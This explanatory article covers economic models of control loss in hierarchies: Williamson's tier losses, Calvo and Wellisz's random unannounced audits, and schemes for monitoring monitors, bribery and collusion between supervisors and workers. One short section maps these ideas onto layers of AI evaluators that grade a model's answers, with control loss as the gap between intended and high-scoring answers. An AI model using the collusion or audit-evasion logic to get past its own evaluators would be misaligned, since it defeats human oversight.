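# Random Unannounced Supervision and Whether Control Loss Limits the Size of Hierarchies

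## What is control loss, and why was it thought to limit the size of organizations?

Control loss is the part of a superior's intention, or of subordinates' effort, that disappears in passing through one tier of a hierarchy. Economists used the idea to explain why firms, government departments and other organizations with a chain of command do not grow without limit. Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that every added tier of management loses a little more control, so a firm that keeps adding tiers must eventually lose more than it gains. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that this need not happen if supervisors check their subordinates at random and the subordinates cannot tell when.

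Economists were asking what limits the size of firms before either paper was written. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained firms as a way to save on the cost of using markets, since an employer who can direct a worker need not find a price and negotiate a contract for each task. This raised the question of why one big firm doesn't do all production. Part of Coase's answer was that as a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organize, and the person in charge makes worse use of people and materials. Coase connected both effects with "diminishing returns to management", a phrase economists already used, but it describes the pattern without explaining its cause. Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, had called the relation between efficiency and size "one of the most serious problems of theory" and attributed it largely to historical accident.

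### Tiers, spans and the principal

*The Theory of the Firm* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1987) describes the firm as a pyramid. Production workers form the lowest tier, a tier of managers supervises them, another tier supervises those managers, and so on up to a single person or body at the top, whom economists call the principal. In a company, the principal is the owner, who pays the wages and other bills and keeps whatever remains.

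The span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one supervisor. It stays small because a supervisor has limited time and attention. Harter's *Span of Control*, an article for the polling company Gallup, reports an average of 12.1 people per manager in American workplaces in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The median manager has five or six, because a minority of very large teams pulls the average up.

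Suppose nobody can supervise more than five people. An owner without managers can then employ five workers. To employ 25, the owner needs five managers, and to employ 125, the owner needs 25 managers and five more people to manage them. With the span fixed at five, the firm can grow only by adding another tier between the owner and the workers. Counting the owner as a tier, a full pyramid with *n* tiers and a span of *s* has s^(n−1) production workers.

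The number of tiers grows slowly as a firm gets larger. With a span of five, a firm of 15,625 workers has seven tiers, and one of a million workers needs ten. The loss at each tier must therefore build up over a fairly short chain to stop a firm from growing.

### Williamson's model

Williamson defined control as the fraction of "the intentions of a superior effectively satisfied by a subordinate", and in the simplest version gave that fraction the same value, *a*, at every step down. If *a* is 0.90, nine tenths of what the owner wants survives the first step, nine tenths of that survives the next, and so on. A firm with *n* tiers has n−1 steps, so a fraction a^(n−1) reaches the workers. Multiply that by the number of workers and the result is the firm's output:

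output = (as)^(n−1)

On the cost side, each tier earns *b* times as much as the tier below it, with *b* above 1. Production workers earn a base wage *w*, their supervisors earn *bw*, the next tier up earns *b*²*w*, and the person at the top draws a salary on the same scale. If each unit of output sells for a price *P*, after the cost of materials, profit is

profit = P(as)^(n−1) − w(s^n − b^n)/(s − b)

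where the last fraction is the sum of everyone's pay, measured in base wages.

Control loss limits the firm's size because, as tiers are added, revenue per production worker eventually falls below the wage bill per production worker. The wage bill per production worker rises at first and then levels off near ws/(s − b), because the extra managers at the top are well paid but very few. Revenue per production worker is Pa^(n−1), which shrinks toward zero as tiers are added, however small the loss at each step.

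To find the best number of tiers, drop the small term b^n/(s − b) from the wage bill, treat *n* as a continuous quantity, and set the derivative of profit to zero. This gives the formula that Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, reports:

n* = 1 + [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))] / ln a

Suppose the span is 5, the wage factor is 1.5, the price is 1 and the base wage is 0.5. A firm with three tiers then has 25 workers who earn 0.5 each, five managers who earn 0.75 each and an owner who draws 1.125, for a wage bill of 17.375. If *a* is 0.90, the workers produce 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, which leaves a profit of 2.875. The table repeats this calculation, using the full wage bill, for other numbers of tiers and for *a* = 0.95.

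| Tiers | Production workers | Wage bill | Profit at a = 0.90 | Profit at a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 25 | 17.38 | **2.88** | 5.19 |
| 4 | 125 | 88.56 | 2.56 | 18.61 |
| 5 | 625 | 445.34 | −35.28 | 63.72 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 2,230.52 | −385.23 | 187.55 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 11,158.27 | −2,854.51 | **327.54** |
| 8 | 78,125 | 55,799.91 | −18,432.96 | −1,242.31 |

The best size is three tiers when each step keeps 90 percent and seven tiers when each step keeps 95 percent. The formula gives 3.55 and 6.93, but a firm must have a whole number of tiers, so the best size has to be found by comparing the whole numbers on either side. The term the formula leaves out hardly matters here because it comes to only 2.44 in the seven-tier firm's wage bill of 11,158.

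Halving the loss at each step, from 10 percent to 5, makes the best firm 625 times as large, with 15,625 workers instead of 25. With no loss, there would be no best size, because revenue per worker would stay at 1 while cost per worker levelled off at about 0.71. This sensitivity makes it hard to use the model to predict how large a particular firm should be. Company accounts don't show *a*, and a modest error in estimating it can change the predicted size from that of a workshop to that of a large corporation. The model is more useful for showing that a constant loss limits firm size than for estimating that limit.

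A wider span helps, since it lets the firm reach the same number of workers through fewer steps. With *a* at 0.90, raising the span from 5 to 10 moves the best size from 25 workers to 10,000. But that comparison holds *a* fixed, and a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each of them. Williamson allowed for this in an extended version in which control falls as the span rises, according to a = exp(−ks²) for some constant *k*. Under that rule, if *a* is 0.90 at a span of 5, it is only about 0.66 at a span of 10, and a firm with the wider span does best with two tiers and ten workers. Williamson found that larger firms should then have more tiers and narrower spans. Mookherjee cautions that this result seems to depend on the function chosen.

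### Where the loss is supposed to come from

Williamson's main evidence for control loss came from Frederic Bartlett's early twentieth-century psychology experiments on what Bartlett called serial reproduction, in which one person passes a story or an argument to the next, who passes it on again. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. The participants were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces the passage in which Williamson draws on these experiments.

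A hierarchy depends on the same kind of relay, with reports travelling up to the owner and instructions travelling down. Each added tier means one more retelling in each direction. Williamson added that an executive who was already fully occupied before the firm expanded cannot take in everything from both its old and new parts. The executive therefore makes decisions with less detail about each part and gives each part less detailed orders.

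In this theory, control loss comes from honest error. Williamson held that it would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' objectives, and would be worse if they did not. Shirking and self-interest are in the background of the argument but, as Mookherjee notes, not in the formal model. This matters for any remedy, because a surprise visit may get an idle worker back to work, but it does little for a worker diligently following a garbled order unless the visitor also notices and corrects the mistake.

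Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the loss multiplies from tier to tier. If 90 percent of the top manager's instructions reach the next manager intact, and 95 percent of those reach the worker intact, then 85.5 percent survive both steps, and there is little reason to expect the garbled ones to be corrected further down. The economists Marris and Mueller had argued otherwise in 1980, using a model in which monitoring can reduce errors and a firm can grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that model on the ground that no copy can be more faithful than its original. Their argument is convincing for Bartlett's chains, where each person saw only the previous version, but less so for a firm, where an owner can bypass three managers and look at the work directly.

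Even if losses multiply from tier to tier, the loss at each tier is an assumption. Williamson chose a value of *a* below 1 and worked out what follows. The experiments make such a value plausible for spoken messages and copied drawings, but they do not measure it in a company, and the equations do not explain why it should stay the same as the firm grows. Mookherjee makes the same criticism of the rate at which wages rise from tier to tier. He reads much of the later research as an attempt to derive both quantities from people's incentives, which had not fully succeeded by 2009.

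Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to extend the communication argument with a computer simulation of one superior and one subordinate who exchange orders and reports over 100 rounds. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of the ten runs they show, and in the other two when they were run longer. An earlier version, in which the quality of the subordinate's reports fell in proportion to the quality of the superior's requests, produced no collapse. Control collapsed only after they made poor requests do disproportionate damage, by raising the quality of the request to the power of 1.2. They defend that choice with Bartlett's finding that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, but the collapse still depends on a number they picked, much as Williamson's limit depends on *a*.

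### Layers of AI evaluators

Developers of AI systems now build similar chains of supervision. They train many models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers often use an AI evaluator, a model that grades, ranks or checks another model's output. Sometimes another evaluator checks those grades, and people look at a small sample of the verdicts. The people are the principal, the evaluators are the middle tiers, and the model doing the task is the production worker. Control loss here is the gap between the answers people meant to reward and the answers that score highly in practice. Williamson's wage arithmetic does not apply, since an evaluator draws no salary and can grade far more answers than a manager can supervise people. As with managers, we cannot take for granted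 that each layer loses a constant share of control, or that checks from above can never recover some of it.

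## How can random inspection keep effort from falling as tiers are added?

Williamson assumed that every tier loses some control. Calvo and Wellisz instead worked out how hard a self-interested employee would choose to work. That choice depends on the employee's wage and audit probability, which is the chance that a supervisor checks that particular person. The number of tiers above the employee doesn't affect it. A firm that can offer the same wage and audit probability at every tier can therefore add tiers without anyone working less.

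### The wage that makes a rare check enough

Holmstrom and Tirole give a simplified version of the model in which each employee either works or shirks. Working takes effort that costs the employee the equivalent of *g* in money. A supervisor with *s* subordinates checks each of them with probability p = 1/s, as if picking one at random each period. A check always reveals whether the employee worked. An employee caught shirking loses that period's wage, and everyone else receives the full wage *w*.

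An employee who works ends up with w − g for certain. One who shirks avoids the cost *g* but keeps the wage only if no check comes, which is worth (1 − p)w on average. Working is at least as good when

w − g ≥ (1 − p)w, or pw ≥ g, or w ≥ g/p = gs

The lowest wage that keeps people working is *g*/*p*. This is an efficiency wage, meaning pay set above what the worker could get elsewhere so that losing it is a penalty for shirking. If *g* is 1 and a supervisor has five subordinates, *p* is 1/5 and each subordinate must earn 5. One unit compensates for the effort, and the other four are a surplus that the employee is afraid to lose. With ten subordinates, the firm saves on supervision, but checks are half as frequent, so the wage has to rise to 10.

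A fine would be much cheaper. Suppose the firm could pay everyone just 1, enough to cover the effort, and take a further 999 from anyone it caught shirking. A one-in-a-thousand chance of inspection would then be enough, since the expected loss from shirking, 0.001 × (1 + 999) = 1, would equal the cost of the effort. One owner could control a thousand people at the lowest possible wage without any managers, or a million with a larger fine.

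Holmstrom and Tirole rule this out by assuming limited liability, which here means that someone caught shirking can lose no more than the wage. They mention that the firm would also be unable to threaten employees with ruin if checks were sometimes mistaken and employees could not tolerate any risk of falling below some minimum income. In either case, the firm has to give employees something worth losing before it can threaten to take it away.

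### Why another tier pays either every time or never

An owner who supervises everyone personally soon faces this cost. If each worker produces 5 and *g* is 1, an owner with *s* workers earns s(5 − s), which is 4 with one worker, 6 with two or three, 4 with four, and nothing with five. Everyone works at all of these sizes. The owner stops hiring because each new worker makes checks rarer for the others, so their wages must rise.

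To see whether managers help, let *V* be what one employee, together with everyone below that employee, brings in after the firm has paid the people below but before it has paid the employee. For a production worker, *V* is simply the worker's output. A supervisor in charge of *s* people, each worth *V*, collects sV and pays each of them gs, which leaves

s(V − gs)

Setting the derivative V − 2gs to zero gives the best span, V/(2g). Putting that span back into the expression gives V²/(4g), which is the value of the supervisor and so the *V* for the next tier up. The same calculation then applies to the supervisor's own boss, and so on up the pyramid. With *g* at 1 and production workers who each produce 5, it gives these figures:

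| Employee's position | Value V | Best span of the supervisor above | Audit probability | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production worker | 5.00 | 2.50 | 40% | 2.50 |
| Supervisor, one tier up | 6.25 | 3.13 | 32% | 3.13 |
| Two tiers up | 9.77 | 4.88 | 20% | 4.88 |
| Three tiers up | 23.84 | 11.92 | 8.4% | 11.92 |
| Four tiers up | 142.11 | 71.05 | 1.4% | 71.05 |

The value column also gives the owner's profit, since the owner is the person at the top. An owner who works alone makes 5, one who supervises workers directly makes 6.25, and one with a tier of managers in between makes 9.77. In the last case, the firm has 3.125 managers and 7.81 workers, who produce 39.06. The workers earn 19.53 and the managers 9.77, which leaves 9.77 for the owner. The conclusion is the same with whole-number spans. Choosing the best one at each step gives values of 5, 6, 9, 20 and 100.

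Workers who each produce 3 give the opposite result. An owner who supervises them can make at most 2.25, and another tier would reduce that to 1.27. The owner does better to produce alone and make 3. Supervision is worthwhile only when V is greater than 4g, because only then is V²/(4g) greater than V. Above that threshold, each new tier raises V and makes the next tier more profitable still, so the best size is either one person or unlimited.

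Holmstrom and Tirole find this unsatisfactory, and point out that the conclusion is very sensitive to how supervision works. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a check were 1/s² instead of 1/s, because a supervisor with more people also spends more time on scheduling and disputes. The wage would then have to be gs², and another tier would pay only if *V* were above 6.75g. The firm whose workers each produce 5, which had no size limit under the original rule, would have no employees. The model does not predict how large firms will be, but it separates the expense of supervision from the loss of effort between tiers, which Williamson's model combined. A firm in this model can stay small because supervision is expensive, even though no effort is lost.

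### Why pay and span rise toward the top

Everyone in the table has the same ability and finds the work equally hard, yet someone four tiers up earns 28 times as much as a production worker. One of Calvo and Wellisz's results is that a firm has a reason to pay "essentially identical employees" differently according to rank.

Adding one subordinate to a manager's span brings in another *V*, but the firm must pay the newcomer and also raise the colleagues' wages, because each of them is now checked less often. For production workers worth 5 each, the extra wages outweigh the gain beyond a span of 2.5. A senior manager is worth much more to the firm because a whole division's output depends on that manager, so the firm gains by hiring more of them even at much higher wages. Spans therefore widen toward the top, where checks are rarer and, in this model, higher pay substitutes for supervision.

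The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. Few chief executives have 71 direct subordinates, and the model produces such spans because only the rising wage limits how many people a supervisor oversees. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, found that wages also fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom in a more general model, where effort can vary between tiers.

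In *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution*, Calvo and Wellisz (1979) dropped their earlier assumption that everyone is equally able. They showed that a firm then puts its more able people in higher positions, and that pay rises with rank even after adjusting for ability. Income should therefore be more unequal than ability. They also found that, up to a point, a minimum wage for production workers increases the number and quality of those workers and reduces the number, quality and pay of supervisors.

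### The proof that effort need not fall

The 1978 paper has a more general model, which Mookherjee describes. Each employee chooses what fraction *e* of the week to work, rather than just whether to work or shirk, and finds each extra hour more tiring than the last. Supervisors divide their working time equally among their subordinates. The more time they have for each person, the more likely they are to find out how much that person worked.

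The penalty is milder than in the simple version. An employee whose supervisor finds out the true figure is paid only for the time worked, so someone who worked 70 percent of the week gets 70 percent of the full wage. If the supervisor does not find out, the firm assumes a full week and pays for it. An extra hour of work therefore raises the employee's pay only if a check happens. If *u* is the value an employee places on income and *v* the burden of effort, the employee chooses *e* to make

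p·u(we) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(e)

as large as possible. The best *e* rises with *p*. It also depends on the wage, but nothing in the expression refers to the employee's tier.

An owner who supervises everyone personally again faces a limit. As the number of workers grows, each worker's chance of being checked falls toward zero and so does effort, but the firm must still pay enough to attract people. Profit is therefore highest at some limited number of workers and some wage. Suppose that a full week's work brings in revenue of 1, and that the owner does best by supervising five workers and spending a fifth of the week on each. If each worker then works 0.9 of the week and costs 0.6 in average pay, the owner makes 5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.5, compared with 1 from working alone.

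Calvo and Wellisz prove that the firm can grow without limit by copying this arrangement at every tier. The owner hires five managers instead of five workers, pays them the same wage and gives each of them one fifth of a week's attention. The managers face the same choice as the workers did, so they also work 0.9 of the week. Each manager can therefore give one fifth of a week to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 people, who face the same choice and also work 0.9 of the week. (Mookherjee describes the span as five at every level, but his equation for supervision time gives 4.5 below the owner, because managers do not work the whole week.) Effort stays at 0.9 however many tiers the firm adds.

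It remains to show that the larger firm makes more money. When the firm adds a tier at the bottom, its current production workers, *M′* in number, become supervisors and stop producing. The firm hires *M* new production workers to put under them. Write *P* for the revenue from a full week's work, *W* for average pay and *s* for the number of people the owner supervises. The change in profit is then

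Pe(M − M′) − WM

Everyone below the new supervisors must get 1/s of a week of supervision, so eM′ = M/s. Substituting this gives

(M/s) × [s(Pe − W) − P]

The first term inside the brackets, s(Pe − W), is what the owner makes by supervising workers directly, and *P* is what the owner would make by working alone. If s(Pe − W) is larger than *P*, every new tier adds to profit, and each adds more than the one before because *M* keeps growing. With the numbers above, the bracketed expression equals 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so each new tier adds a tenth of *M*.

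| Tiers, counting the owner | Production workers | Revenue | Wage bill | Profit | Profit per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 20.25 | 16.50 | 3.75 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 101.3 | 91.13 | 77.25 | 13.88 | 0.137 |
| 5 | 455.6 | 410.06 | 350.63 | 59.44 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 2,050.3 | 1,845.28 | 1,580.81 | 264.47 | 0.129 |

The cost of managers reduces profit per production worker by more than half between the two-tier firm and the six-tier firm, but profit levels off just below 0.129 instead of continuing toward zero. Revenue per worker stays at 0.9, whereas in Williamson's model it shrinks with every tier.

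The condition on profit means that the owner must make more from an hour of supervising than from an hour of producing. If this holds for the owner, it holds for every manager who supervises in the same way. The simple version contains the same condition, since an owner makes V²/(4g) by supervising workers and *V* by working alone. Equal wages and equal spans at every tier are enough for unlimited profit, so the proof does not require the firm to find its best structure. A firm that raised pay and spans toward the top could only do better.

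### What has to hold at each tier

Because the owner supervises the managers, they do their work, which includes supervising the people under them, so those people work too. The same reasoning applies at each tier down to the bottom of the firm. Nobody needs to make skip-level inspections, which check work two or more tiers below, so the owner of the six-tier firm never has to see a production worker.

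Holmstrom and Tirole observe that if one manager stops supervising, everyone below that manager shirks too. In the four-tier firm above, one idle manager directly under the owner would leave 4.5 supervisors and about 20 production workers, who produce a fifth of the firm's output, without effective checks. The owner has no superior and so needs another reason to work. In the general model, the owner works because the owner keeps the profit. In the simple version, Holmstrom and Tirole assume that the person at the top works, and suggest that pressure from labour or capital markets is the reason.

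The checks must also be accurate and honestly reported. A supervisor who finds someone idle must tell the firm rather than keep quiet in exchange for a share of the wage. The firm must be able to observe a manager's hours of supervision as reliably as a worker's hours of production. This is a strong assumption, because a manager at a desk may or may not be supervising anyone. Supervisors must also keep checking at the promised rate even when, as in the simple version, everybody works and the checks never find anyone idle.

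Under these assumptions, Calvo and Wellisz prove that effort need not fall as a hierarchy gets deeper, and that a firm that profits from supervision at all can profit from any number of tiers. The second result also assumes that the firm can sell any amount of output at the same price and keep hiring workers on the same terms. Neither result covers Williamson's garbled messages, because the checks measure only hours worked.

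The same reasoning applies to grading, with a less demanding assumption about accuracy. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) describes a scheme for online workers who estimate numerical answers, such as the grade an assignment deserves. The workers form a tree, and each shares a task with the worker above without knowing which task it is. The subordinate's penalty is proportional to the squared difference between their answers. If the superior's errors are random, they add the same amount to the average penalty whether the subordinate was careful or careless. Being careful therefore lowers the subordinate's average penalty by the same amount whether the superior is precise or imprecise.

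The proof again starts with a truthful supervisor at the top and works down one level at a time. The incentive is as strong at the bottom of the tree as just below the top, and the supervisor's workload stays constant however many workers join. But the superiors' errors must average to zero. If they all tended to grade too generously, a subordinate could reduce the expected penalty by being generous too, and the bias would pass down the tree uncorrected.

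### What changes when people know they are being watched

Calvo and Wellisz also considered announced supervision, in which employees know exactly when their supervisor is watching. Employees then work only while they are watched, so a worker whom the owner watches for one fifth of the week works for one fifth of the week.

The proof fails if employees know when they will be inspected, because an hour of supervision then produces only an hour of work. With random inspection, one fifth of a week of a supervisor's time produced 0.9 of a week of work, so each hour of supervision produced 4.5 hours of work one tier down. Those 4.5 hours, if spent on supervision, produced about 20 hours of work at the tier below, which is why the firm could grow into a pyramid.

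Managers cannot fix this. If the owner watches each of five managers for one fifth of the week, each manager supervises for one fifth of the week, so together they provide one week of supervision. That gets one week of work from the people below them, however many there are. The firm's total output can never exceed what the owner could have produced alone, and the owner must also pay everybody. Mookherjee explains that getting *n* people to work a given fraction of the week takes *n* times that fraction of the owner's week. The owner's time therefore limits how many people the firm can employ if each is to put in a reasonable effort.

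Calvo and Wellisz wrote only that loss of control "may" limit the firm in this case, and they were right to be cautious, because the calculation assumes that a supervisor watches one person at a time. A supervisor who can see ten people across a workshop gets ten hours of work from each hour of watching, even if all ten know when they are being watched, so tiers can again multiply effort.

Mookherjee notes that the limit also disappears once checks are unpredictable enough for one supervisor to keep more than one subordinate working as hard as the supervisor does. The firm can then grow, but growing may not be profitable. If employees work 0.9 of the week and cost 0.6, as in the example above, taller firms earn higher profits only if an hour of supervision produces more than three hours of work. At exactly three hours, each production worker's share of the managers' pay approaches 0.3 as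 the firm gets taller, which uses up the margin between 0.9 and 0.6.

Many real checks fall between random and announced, because employees recognize some of them. Suppose employees in the simple version notice half of all checks in time to start working, so that only the other half deter shirking. With a span of *s*, the chance that a period which looks unsupervised actually contains a check falls from 1/s to 1/(2s − 1), so the wage has to rise from gs to g(2s − 1). If *g* is 1 and each worker produces 5, an owner can now make at most 4.5 by supervising, less than the 5 from working alone. The firm that could grow without limit now shrinks to one person, even though supervisors would check as often as before. A firm whose workers each produce 7 could still grow, but it would have to pay more for the same effort.

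## Who checks the inspectors, and what if they collude with the people they inspect?

Calvo and Wellisz assume in their proof that the firm can see how hard its supervisors work and that supervisors report honestly. Economists who dropped the first assumption found that a firm can still grow without limit, though under stricter conditions. Dishonest reports are a more serious problem.

### Judging supervisors by the work below them

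An owner who cannot see a supervisor's effort can look at the work the supervisor is supposed to improve. *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (Datta, 1996) considers firms that pay supervisors according to the quality of production on the shop floor. The owner judges that quality through skip-level inspections.

The quality of the work is an imperfect sign of supervision. Suppose that supervised workers do bad work 10 percent of the time and unsupervised workers do bad work 60 percent of the time. If the owner could observe the supervisor's effort, the wage would again be *g*/*p*, the cost of effort divided by the audit probability. If the supervisor instead loses the wage whenever the owner finds bad work, an idle supervisor is only 50 percentage points more likely than a diligent one to fail an inspection. The wage must therefore be

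w ≥ g / [p × (0.6 − 0.1)] = 2g/p

If *g* is 1 and the owner checks the level below one of five supervisors each period, the wage rises from 5 to 10. A diligent supervisor still loses that wage in 2 percent of periods through bad luck.

The tier does not appear in this formula. If an idle manager leaves everyone below without effective supervision, shop-floor work suffers equally whether that manager is one tier up or four. As long as everyone else in the chain is working, the firm can learn as much about a senior manager as about a foreman from one worker's output. It can then use the same wage and audit probability at every tier, as in the original proof. Mookherjee reports that the proof carries over to Datta's setting "under plausible assumptions".

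Datta's summary is more cautious, and describes growth beyond a certain size as "more difficult" when supervisors' effort is hidden. The example shows how both descriptions can be right. If each worker produces 5 on average, an owner who supervises workers directly makes a profit of 6.25, but adding a tier of managers at the doubled wage would reduce it to about 5.20. If each worker produces 6, the same step raises profit from 9 to about 10.58, and every further tier raises it again. Hidden effort therefore makes it harder for a firm to start growing, but doesn't limit the size of a firm that can. This would change if some foremen kept working under an idle boss. Inspecting the shop floor would then reveal less about managers higher up, and their wages would have to rise with each tier.

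Masatoshi Tsumagari, in a 1999 working paper that Mookherjee describes, gave supervisors overlapping areas and checked their reports against each other. Foremen could be arranged in a ring, for example, with each sharing a few workers with the foreman on either side. A foreman who invents a report on a shared worker risks contradicting a neighbour who checked on that worker. The firm can grow by adding foremen to the ring. Each foreman still has two neighbours, so the risk of contradiction stays the same, and the firm adds no tiers through which losses could build up. Mookherjee reports that the firm's size is again unbounded under reasonable conditions.

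Comparing reports is useful only if the correct report varies. If everyone on the shop floor always works, two idle foremen can write "working" every day without contradicting each other.

### Planting something for the inspector to find

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a way to pay an inspector when only the inspector knows whether an inspection took place. The 2010 draft introduces it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a flat wage, Bob has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, Bob can collect it without counting.

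Ann solves this by taking money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights, she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the till to know which report will earn his wage.

Rahman's basic example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Friday's work and Robinson's checking each take effort worth 1. The principal usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson does not know which instruction Friday received, and the principal pays him only if his report matches it.

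Suppose that the principal tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time. Rahman's formula then pays Robinson 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking. When the principal asks him to check, Robinson has three main options:

| What Robinson does | Pay if Friday was told to work (90%) | Pay if Friday was told to shirk (10%) | Average pay | Average pay minus effort |
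|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rests and reports "worked" | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests and reports "shirked" | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

At these rates, Robinson does equally well whether he checks or rests, so he is willing to check but has no reason to prefer it. If both payments rise by a tenth, he does better by checking, because he ends up with 1.2 instead of the 1.1 he would get by resting.

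Robinson doesn't need to check every period. If the principal asks him to check in a random fifth of periods, Friday can receive 5 when Robinson confirms that Friday worked as instructed, and nothing otherwise. Friday's pay then averages 1 per period, which just covers his effort.

The principal must sometimes tell Friday to shirk, and lose his output, because if Friday always worked, Robinson could always report "worked" without looking. The principal can give this instruction as rarely as one period in a thousand, but the reward for reporting the shirking then has to be 1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real organizations may not be able to make such large payments. A harmless signal would avoid the lost output. For example, Friday could change the colour of his socks, and Robinson would have to report the colour.

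Airport security uses planted errors in this way. Real bombs are so rare that a screener who passes every bag without looking will almost always be right. The US Transportation Security Administration therefore superimposes images of bombs on screeners' displays and sends testers through with hidden weapons. Rahman gives other examples. Police departments in Oakland and New York left wallets of marked money near randomly selected officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, workers who judge the quality of images occasionally receive one whose quality is already known.

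These tests need not lead to an endless chain of monitors watching monitors. Suppose a monitor does something other than the assigned check. If this changes the pattern of reports, the principal can discourage it through pay. If it never changes the pattern, whatever the workers do, it catches idle workers just as well as the assigned check. For example, a screener who finds a quicker way to read scans and misses nothing extra does no harm. Rahman proves that when people have a finite number of options, the monitor cannot always have another option that is both more attractive and undetectable.

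Rahman's title comes from a question that the economists Alchian and Demsetz asked in 1972. They answered that the monitor should be the owner, who keeps the profit and so has a reason to watch. Rahman objects that an owner who must pay the worker, Friday, for confirmed work would prefer not to confirm it once it is done. In his example, a third party gives the instructions and makes the payments.

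The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If Friday tells Robinson his instruction, Robinson can give the right report without checking, and Friday can shirk without losing his pay. Rahman points out that they may still keep the secret, since neither gains by breaking the rules alone if he expects the other to follow them. But the scheme doesn't stop two people who trust each other from cheating together.

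### What bribery costs the owner

Mookherjee describes an early model of this problem from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner employs a worker whose output depends on effort and on conditions that only the worker sees, such as the quality of the day's materials. A supervisor sometimes finds proof of whether conditions are good or bad and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it.

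Without a supervisor, the worker can slack off on a good day and claim that conditions were bad. Suppose that reaching the bad-day target takes effort worth 3 on a bad day but only 1 on a good day. If the owner pays 3 for reaching that target, a worker who does only that much on a good day comes out 2 ahead. To get more output on a good day, the owner must pay enough that working harder also leaves the worker 2 ahead. An honest supervisor who proves that conditions are good saves the owner that 2.

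The worker would therefore pay the supervisor up to 2 to hide the proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor 2 for producing the proof. This reward equals the whole saving, but the owner can recover it through the salary. If the supervisor finds such proof in one period out of four, the rewards average 0.5 per period. A supervisor who does not mind risk will accept a salary that is 0.5 lower, so the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing on average.

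The owner loses if the supervisor dislikes an uncertain income, because the supervisor will want extra pay for bearing the risk. Giving the worker weaker incentives leaves less money for bribes, so the owner can offer the supervisor smaller rewards, but the worker then makes less effort. Even so, hiring a supervisor is usually worthwhile in Tirole's model. Even a supervisor who cannot bear any risk may be useful, if cheap enough to hire, because the worker wants the owner to see proof of bad conditions and so has no reason to suppress it.

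The worker can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to allow for this and to make supervising costly for the supervisor. They found that the owner can ignore such agreements when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

### Outside auditors and corruptible ones

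In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. Under the best contract, shareholders may use the internal auditor routinely and send an external one at random.

Suppose a manager will pay up to 2 to suppress a bad report, and an internal auditor caught lying loses a job worth 20 more than the next best one. If an external audit always exposes the lie, sending one a tenth of the time is enough, because the expected loss of 0.1 × 20 matches the largest bribe. If the shareholders double the manager's punishment, and this doubles the bribe the manager is willing to pay, they must send external auditors twice as often or give the internal auditor twice as much to lose. Kofman and Lawarree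 found that, for this reason, the harshest possible punishment is not the best policy, even though auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried a related remedy by having a second team re-check environmental auditors' readings.

The threat of an audit must also be credible. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit to auditing in advance, and found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when the penalties for fraud are severe. Deterring every bribe may cost too much. In Kofman and Lawarree (1996), *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. A reward large enough to keep the dishonest ones from accepting bribes must also go to auditors who would have refused anyway, so tolerating some bribery may be cheaper.

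The principal may have no auditor who is certain to be honest. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) showed that two corruptible supervisors can then check each other. Suppose a worker would gain 10 from a false report, and so can offer each supervisor a bribe of at most 5. If the reports disagree, the principal gives the truthful supervisor a reward of 6 and the liar a penalty worth 6. If one supervisor lies, the other gets 6 for telling the truth and 5 for lying. If one tells the truth, the other gets nothing for telling the truth and loses 1 by lying. Each supervisor therefore does better by being honest, although both would make 5 if they could trust each other to lie. For this reason the principal must keep them from communicating, and collusion becomes more likely if they work together repeatedly.

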